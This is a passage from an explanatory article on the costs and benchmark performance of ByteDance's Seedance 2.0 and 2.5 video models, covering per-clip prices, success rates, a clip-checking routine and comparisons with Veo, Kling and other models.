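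ByteDance says in its technical report that the model can "significantly reduce production costs" by replacing filming and visual effects work, but it gives no budget for a film. At $8.80 per scene, a one-minute film of four 15-second scenes would cost about $35 to generate. This excludes the labor of writing prompts, watching rejected clips and editing, which could easily cost more than the clips.

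### Prices in China and for version 2.5

Developers pay by the token on Volcano Engine. 凤凰网科技's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026), a report in the technology section of the Chinese news site Phoenix, lists version 2.5 at 70 yuan per million tokens, or 42 yuan if the input includes video. Both prices are about 50% higher than version 2.0's 720p prices of 46 and 28 yuan.

To turn this into a price per second, we need to know what a token covers. If it corresponds to one cell of the grid in Seedance 1.0, which spans 16 by 16 pixels and four frames, then one second of 720p video at 24 frames a second contains

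80 × 45 × 6 = 21,600 tokens

At 46 yuan per million, that costs 0.99 yuan. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Hit a Wall* reports a similar price for the Jimeng app, roughly one yuan ($0.14) per second, so the assumption is probably right. A 15-second clip then costs about 15 yuan ($2.10) in version 2.0 and 23 yuan ($3.20) in version 2.5. A full 30-second clip in version 2.5 costs about 45 yuan ($6.35).

Subscriptions can cost more. GenCost's *How Many Seedance 2.5 Videos Do You Get with Dreamina Basic?* (2026) calculates that Dreamina's $15 monthly plan covers about eight five-second clips from version 2.5 at 720p, at $1.76 each, or about $0.35 per second. At this rate, a 30-second clip would use more than two-thirds of the month's credits.

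Long clips also put more money at risk in each attempt. Suppose each 15-second half of a 30-second clip independently has a 51.23% chance of being good. Both halves would be good only 26% of the time, so generating the clip in one piece would cost almost twice as much, on average, as generating two 15-second clips separately and joining them at a cut. This is a reason to save the full 30 seconds for scenes that need an unbroken take.

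### When a cheaper version saves money

Seedance 2.0 Fast costs $0.24 per second at Higgsfield, 20% less than the standard model. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0 Fast* describes it as faster but somewhat lower in quality, with the same kinds of input, including reference files, editing and extension. Scenario's *Seedance 2.0 Fast* lists a maximum of 15 seconds at 720p, but the company has retired this version and directs users to Seedance 2.5 Flash.

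Seedance 2.0 mini is cheaper still. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported a price cut on 16 June in *Seedance 2.0 mini价格下降* (2026). A further discount ran from 7 August to 7 September, when mini cost as little as about 0.2 yuan per second at 720p, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026). At that price, a 15-second clip cost about 3 yuan, or 42 cents.

A lower price helps only if the cheaper version doesn't fail too often. The table shows how often each version would have to produce a good clip to match the standard model's cost per good clip, if the standard model succeeds 51.23% of the time:

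| Version | Price compared with standard 2.0 | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mini, at the August discount | 80% lower | 10% |
| 2.0 Fast | 20% lower | 41% |
| 2.5 | 52% higher | 78% |

ByteDance's technical report has no separate scores for Fast, so users have to measure its success rate themselves, for example by running the same ten prompts through both versions. Mini could fail often and still be the cheapest, but at a success rate of 10% a user would have to wait for and watch about ten clips to get a good one. Mini is best for rough drafts and simple scenes. For short clips, version 2.5 is worth its higher price only if it is considerably more reliable or the user needs something 2.0 can't do, such as changing a line of dialogue in a finished clip.

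## Testing whether the result is good enough

The cost of a good clip depends on what the user counts as good. Published tests measure how well Seedance 2.0 performs in general, but someone still has to watch each clip to decide whether it works in a particular film.

### A check for a single clip

The check takes a few minutes. It works best if the user writes down what the clip has to contain before generating it, because a beautiful picture makes it easy to forget what is missing. They can then watch the clip once normally and once without sound, and listen to it once without the picture. After that, they go through these points, with examples from the umbrella scene:

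| Point | What to do | A reason to reject the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Put one frame of each character from every shot next to the reference picture | The porter's beard changes after a cut, or there are two women in red raincoats |
| Motion | Watch hands, feet and anything people touch at half speed | Fingers pass through the umbrella handle |
| Cuts | Count the shots, then compare the frames on either side of each cut | The characters swap sides, look past each other, or hold an umbrella that has closed by itself |
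| References | Take each uploaded file in turn and find what the prompt told the model to copy | The camera ignores the reference clip, or the flower shop from the portrait appears |
| Sound | Follow the script while listening, then watch the mouths | Someone adds words, or the wrong mouth moves |
| Unwanted changes | Play an edited clip next to its source | The rain stops, although the prompt only replaced the porter |

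Many of these faults are easy to miss because each shot looks fine by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore gave *PersonaShot* separate measures for the state of objects, where people stand and where they look. The two women in red raincoats are an example of what Zhang and colleagues call identity splitting, in which a model treats several pictures of one person as several people.

An editor can replace a wrong sound or trim a late cut, but if a face changes, the shot usually has to be generated again. Showing the clip to someone who didn't write the prompt also helps, because the writer knows what is supposed to happen and may not notice that the clip doesn't show it.

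Users who count passes and failures soon have their own success rate, which is a better basis for a budget than ByteDance's.

### How ByteDance tests its model

ByteDance developed SeedVideoBench 2.0 with experts from the media industry. It covers text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video, and divides the work with uploaded files into four groups:

- Reference tasks copy a subject, movement, visual effect or style.
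- Editing tasks change a clip's subject, style, scene or sound.
- Extension tasks continue the plot or lengthen the clip in either direction.
- Combination tasks join two kinds of work, such as replacing a person in a video with someone from a picture.

Software measures the qualities that ByteDance considers objective, such as stable motion. Experts, some of them from advertising and game production, rate subjective qualities such as aesthetics. Their ratings are blind, which normally means they don't know which model made a clip. *Seedance 2.0* doesn't specify whether each published score comes from software, people or both.

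The experts also judge whether the camera work supports the story, whether the model can turn a vague prompt into a coherent and engaging plot, and whether lighting, color, costumes and sets belong together. ByteDance has published scores for aesthetics but none for camera language or plot design, even though it promotes the model for storytelling.

In a separate realism study, evaluators tried to tell Seedance 2.0's clips from real footage. ByteDance used the results to adjust how the model's videos look, but it hasn't published how often the evaluators guessed wrong. It also hasn't said whether the same people later rated the finished model. If they did, the model may suit their taste better than other viewers'.

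### The overall scores

These are the averages for text-to-video and image-to-video, all out of 5. The competitor in each case is the best model from another company.

| | Text-to-video, Seedance 2.0 | Text-to-video, best competitor | Image-to-video, Seedance 2.0 | Image-to-video, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 (Kling 3.0) | 3.35 | 2.80 (Kling 3.0) |
| Following the prompt, picture | 3.43 | 2.81 (Sora 2 Pro) | 3.46 | 2.87 (Veo 3.1) |
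| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 (Kling 3.0) | – | – |
| Preserving the starting image | – | – | 3.31 | 3.18 (Kling 3.0) |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.76 (Sora 2 Pro) | 3.61 | 2.89 (Kling 3.0) |
| Synchronization | 3.75 | 2.78 (Kling 3.0) | 3.54 | 2.83 (Kling 3.0) |
| Following the prompt, sound | 3.56 | 2.92 (Sora 2 Pro) | 3.70 | 2.85 (Kling 3.0) |

Reference-to-video has its own measures:

| | Seedance 2.0 | Best competitor |
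|---|---|---|
| Task following (1–3) | 2.50 | 2.32 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Following the prompt (1–3) | 2.52 | 2.08 (Vidu Q2 Pro) |
| Reference alignment (1–5) | 3.03 | 2.37 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Editing consistency (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.37 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Motion (1–5) | 3.24 | 2.38 (Vidu Q2 Pro) |

Seedance 2.0 came first on every line. Among the scores out of 5, its smallest leads were for preserving a starting image and for leaving the rest of a clip unchanged during an edit, so its advantage is greater in making new material than in preserving what the user supplied. Its motion score was 3.75 from text alone, but 3.35 with a starting image and 3.24 with references. The prompts differed, so the supplied files may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

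Few clips were excellent. In text-to-video, 10.43% got 5 out of 5 for motion and 9.20% for aesthetics.

The usability rate doesn't always reflect progress. For aesthetics, it fell slightly from 96.93% in Seedance 1.5 to 96.32% in version 2.0, even though the share of clips scoring 4 or more rose from 21.78% to 61.66%.

### How many clips the scores rest on

ByteDance doesn't report the number of clips, the number of raters or how often they agreed. Readers can infer the number of clips from the percentages, because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of clips.

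The smallest sample that fits all the picture percentages is 326 clips. The 97.55% usability rate for motion would then be 318 clips, and the 84.97% for following the prompt would be 277. A sample of 163 would fit the motion rate, with 159 usable clips, but the prompt rate would then mean 138.5 clips. The same method gives about 278 clips for image-to-video and 22 for extension, where 31.82% is 7 out of 22. All these sample sizes are inferences, and multiples of them would fit as well.

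The percentages for Kling 2.6 and Kling 3.0 are also consistent with a total of 326 clips, but those for Sora 2 Pro are consistent with about 315 and those for Veo 3.1 with about 289. These last two models may have refused some prompts, in which case the averages don't cover quite the same scenes.

With the sample size, we can estimate how far a success rate might be off by chance. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives this range:

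( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of successes, n is the number of clips, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The results for three of ByteDance's figures are:

| | Inferred count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable motion, text-to-video | 318 of 326 | 97.55% | 95.2% to 98.8% |
| Full marks for extension, Seedance 2.0 | 7 of 22 | 31.82% | 16% to 53% |
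| Full marks for extension, Veo 3.1 | 8 of 9 | 88.89% | 57% to 98% |

The motion figure is precise, but the extension figure is very rough. The chance of three good extensions in a row for the one-minute film, estimated at 3%, could be anywhere from 0.4% to 15%. Veo's lead is still probably real, since the bottom of its range is above the top of Seedance's.

Scores for single categories are rough too, since many seem to be averages of only 7 or 14 clips. Judging by the spread of the motion ratings, the margin of error is about ±0.5 points for 7 clips and ±0.35 for 14. For example, on prompts about animals or objects that behave like people, Veo 3.1 scored 3.00 for following instructions and Seedance 2.0 scored 2.86. If each average covers seven clips, their totals differ by only one point, 21 to 20.

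The overall averages are much more precise. Seedance 2.0 leads Kling 3.0 by 0.65 for motion, with a margin of error of only about 0.1. Its lead for preserving a starting image is 0.13 with the same margin of error, so that lead is only just larger than chance would explain.

These margins account only for chance in which clips were chosen. ByteDance chose the prompts, the qualities to rate and the competitors, and any of these choices could favor its own model. Without figures on how closely the experts agreed, we also can't tell whether a second group would have given similar scores.

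### What people prefer in blind votes

Arena, the website for blind votes between two clips, doesn't rely on ByteDance's raters. It turns the votes into scores similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In the usual Elo formula, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

P = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((B − A)/400) )

where A and B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

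In April, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,450 on Arena's text-to-video board, based on 2,702 votes, while Veo 3.1 scored 1,371. Each score had a margin of error of about 15 points, so Seedance's true win rate against Veo was probably between 58% and 64%. In image-to-video, Seedance led Grok Imagine Video by only 29 points, a win rate of 54%. Arena marked these early results as preliminary, but on 12 May ByteDance's top entry was still first in text-to-video, with 1,457 points from 22,185 votes.

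By December, newer models had overtaken it. These are selected scores from Arena (2026) for text-to-video and from Arena's image-to-video board, both dated 1 December:

| | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,541 | 1,510 |
| Kling 4.0 | 1,505 | 1,498 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,487 | 1,495 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,480 | 1,479 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,476 | 1,483 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,456 | 1,495 |

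Seedance 2.0 had fallen to seventh on both boards because better competitors had arrived. Voters hadn't turned against it, and its lead over Veo 3.1 with sound had grown from 81 points in April to 116. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on both boards and would be expected to beat Seedance 2.0 in about 59% of text-to-video votes. Its median price was also lower, at $0.70 per video, compared with $1.66 for Seedance 2.0 and $2.31 for Seedance 2.5.

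Small score gaps on these leaderboards mean little. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), treats scores within the margin of error as ties and notes that the votes measure taste rather than ability.

Rankings can differ between voting sites. In spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led three of the four video categories on Artificial Analysis, although Seedance 2.0 was ahead of it on Arena. Seedance 2.0 is first on Artificial Analysis' later *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, apparently from late summer, with 1,191 points. MiniMax H3 has 1,184 and Gemini Omni Flash 1,182, with margins of seven to nine points, so the three are practically tied. Seedance 2.0 also leads the site's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1,211.

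### Why votes reveal little about reference control

Text-to-video has no reference files to follow, and image-to-video normally has only the starting picture. Voters also give one verdict on the whole clip. If one model copies every thrust in the fencing clip but makes the platform look dull, and another invents an easier fight in beautiful light, the second could easily win the vote, although its clip would be useless to a director who needs those exact moves.

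Arena's video editing leaderboard is more relevant because each job starts from an existing clip. According to Agentpedia, a site about AI tools, Seedance 2.0 ranked first on 29 June with 1,377 points, ahead of Gemini Omni Flash with 1,347 and Kling O3 Pro with 1,251. With a 126-point lead over Kling, Seedance would be expected to win about two-thirds of votes between them. This fits what Long and colleagues found, that Seedance preserves more of the original clip.

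A buyer can use the same method to compare two services on their own material by running 20 typical jobs through both, hiding the services' names and asking a colleague to choose the better result each time, with the reference files on screen. If the services were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only 4% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that one is better. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, so it wouldn't show which service is better.

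### A test with several references

Zhang and colleagues designed MultiRef-Compass, from July 2026, for jobs in which a model has to combine several references. Its 350 tasks fall into four sets, which the researchers call boards:

- **One person, several views.** The model has to recognize that the pictures show the same person.
- **Mixed references.** A task might combine a person, an object and a place.
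- **Several characters or objects with different roles.** The model has to give each one the right action, position or line.
- **Video and audio references.** These 50 tasks add a moving subject or a voice to scenes like those in the previous two sets.

One task combines two people and a stringed instrument from separate pictures. Over four shots, one person plucks the instrument while the other claps along and finally raises a palm to stop the music. About 30% of the prompts are for multi-shot videos, and 70% include speech.

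The researchers compared eight models on 13 measures. A fourteenth, voice likeness, applied only to tasks with audio references. Software measured technical quality, likeness and lip sync. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest from 1 to 5, then compared its judgments of different models and corrected inconsistencies. For example, it had failed some clips because nobody "adjusted" a plant's position, even though someone picked the plant up and put it somewhere else.

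Likeness was difficult to measure because a model can get a high score by pasting the reference picture into the video. The researchers therefore multiplied the software's likeness score by a number from 0 to 1 for how naturally the subject fits in. This dropped SkyReels-V3, which had pasted in a picture, from fifth place to eighth.

These are the results for the 300 tasks without video or audio references:

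| | Seedance 2.0 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality, picture | 0.223 | 0.237 (Gemini Omni) |
| Technical quality, sound | 7.46 | 7.77 (HappyHorse 1.1) |
| Plausible bodies and objects | 3.95 | 3.91 (Gemini Omni) |
| Likeness to the references | 0.610 | 0.616 (Kling 3.0) |
| Fine details preserved | 4.85 | 4.85 (HappyHorse 1.1) |
| Each reference in its right role | 4.64 | 4.63 (Gemini Omni) |
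| Lip sync | 3.17 | 4.53 (Gemini Omni) |
| Sounds that fit the events | 4.85 | 4.84 (Kling 3.0) |
| Sounds from the right source | 4.85 | 4.94 (HappyHorse 1.1) |
| Visual instructions followed | 4.71 | 4.70 (HappyHorse 1.1) |
| Sound instructions followed | 4.64 | 4.71 (Kling 3.0) |
| Correct spoken words | 4.79 | 4.86 (Kling 3.0) |
| Events in the right order | 4.71 | 4.76 (Wan 2.7) |

Seedance 2.0 ranked first overall because it had few weaknesses. It came first on five measures, including one tie, and second on another five, but most of its leads were small. So for a typical job with several pictures, the choice between the best models may depend more on price or a particular need, such as lip sync, than on overall rank.

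The large gap in lip sync is less serious than it looks. The scoring software works only on steady faces seen from the front, so the researchers could score only 47 of Seedance's videos, compared with 84 of Gemini Omni's. They warn that the measure penalizes models whose characters move their heads more.

Averaged over the models, the likeness score for people fell from 0.693 in scenes with one person to 0.541 in scenes where several characters or objects had separate roles. Scores for objects and backgrounds stayed at about 0.65 to 0.68. Part of the drop may come from the software, which has more trouble with small, turned or partly hidden faces. Even so, the drop is a reason to check faces in group scenes especially carefully.

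On the tasks with video and audio references, the researchers published scores only for Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0. Seedance kept the reference voice better, scoring 2.69 to Kling's 1.72, but neither did so reliably. Kling was more accurate with the spoken words, scoring 4.56 to Seedance's 4.00.

Four people also compared clips from the same tasks, and their preferences produced nearly the same ranking of models as the automatic scores (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). That supports the comparison between models, but the judge could still be wrong about a particular clip. Safety filters blocked 18 of the 300 jobs for Seedance 2.0 and 55 for Gemini Omni, so the models' averages cover different tasks. The overall ranking, however, uses only tasks that every model completed. Some of the researchers belong to the Kling team, which makes Seedance's first place more convincing than it would be in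 a test by ByteDance.

### Tests with several shots

*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sounds come from the right source, both within a shot and after a cut. Its 900 text-only prompts cover nine kinds of sound, such as speech, animals and instruments. Of these, 439 are for a single shot and 461 are for two to nine shots. Seedance 2.5 scored highest in both groups and 2.0 came second, but MiniMax H3 was practically level with them on the single-shot prompts.

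Seedance 2.0 did clearly worse when the prompt asked for several shots:

| | One shot | Several shots |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (0–100) | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| Plausible motion (0–1) | 0.983 | 0.783 |
| Requested sounds (0–1) | 0.715 | 0.613 |
| Dialogue that matches the script (0–1) | 0.884 | 0.589 |
| Right speaker (2–10) | 8.08 | 5.94 |

Seedance 2.0's score fell from 78.0 with one shot to 70.0 with nine, a smaller drop than the 10.7-point average for the nine models that could make several shots. Its largest drop came between one shot and two. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the formula for several shots includes an extra measure. The clips also lasted only about ten seconds, so each of nine shots got little more than a second, and some of the missing dialogue may not have fitted.

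The researchers found that models often cut off long lines and filled the time left after short ones with unrequested speech. When two people had to speak at once, the models usually made them take turns, dropped a line, or moved both mouths to the same words. Background sound often disappeared during speech. An editor can check for all of these problems.

Three people also rated each video, and their rankings correlated fairly well with the automatic scores, at 0.83 for single-shot videos and 0.78 for multi-shot videos. The correlation for plausible motion was weaker, at 0.60, so the drop in that score is less certain than the problems with speech.

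Wang and colleagues focused on people and based their tasks on about 1,000 sequences from real, edited videos. Their results table lists the model only as "Seedance", but the paper cites the report on version 2.0. The model scored 0.793 out of 1 when the prompt described each shot and 0.766 when the prompt described the whole story, which slightly favors writing a shot list.

Seedance was good at keeping objects in the same state (0.928) and fairly good at following the 180-degree rule (0.818) and matching eyelines (0.813). It scored lowest on changing facial expressions smoothly (0.562) and developing emotion believably (0.617). A character may therefore keep the same coat and umbrella throughout but go from fear to calm for no reason. An identity check can catch this if it compares expressions as well as faces on either side of a cut.

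Seedance led in both settings, but mostly against research systems and models with downloadable weights. The comparison didn't include Kling or Veo, so it doesn't show whether Seedance is better at continuity than its main commercial competitors.

### Where company and outside results agree and clash

The outside tests support ByteDance's claim that Seedance 2.0 was among the best video models of early 2026. They also confirm several weaknesses the company admits, including scenes with multiple people and voice copying.

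The results for sound are less clear. In ByteDance's tests, Seedance 2.0 had a large lead over every competitor, but those tests didn't include LTX-2.3, a model with downloadable weights. *CAST-Bench* tested both models, and on its eight sound measures for single shots, Seedance 2.0 averaged 76.3 and LTX-2.3 averaged 75.2. Someone who mainly needs good sound in one-shot clips may have a free alternative in LTX-2.3, although it scored lower for the picture.

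Veo 3.1's ranking for synchronization depends on how it is measured. ByteDance's text-to-video ratings placed it last of six models, but in single-shot tests by Liu and colleagues, its lip movements matched the timing of the speech more closely than Seedance 2.0's. Seedance's mouth shapes fit the words better. A rater probably notices both timing and mouth shape, while software measures them separately.

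There is a similar disagreement about visual quality. Software scored Veo 3.1 slightly higher than Seedance 2.0 (0.951 to 0.914), but ByteDance's raters preferred Seedance by a wide margin (3.67 to 2.88). Arena's voters don't judge visual quality alone, but their clear preference for Seedance is closer to the raters' view.

For version 2.5, ByteDance Seed promised "notable gains in image, audio, and motion quality". In outside tests, the gains for ordinary prompts were small, at 7 points on Arena and about one point out of 100 on *CAST-Bench*'s multi-shot prompts. 钛媒体's hands-on review, *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, found the new version steadier over longer clips but still lacking in details. The improvement was larger on *ORAV*'s tasks with motion and effect references. The upgrade therefore makes most sense for people who use reference files or need longer clips.

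No outside test seems to have measured how well either version extends a clip, so the best available figure for version 2.0 is 7 successes in 22 attempts. Anyone whose film depends on extensions should try at least 20 of their own before committing to a budget.
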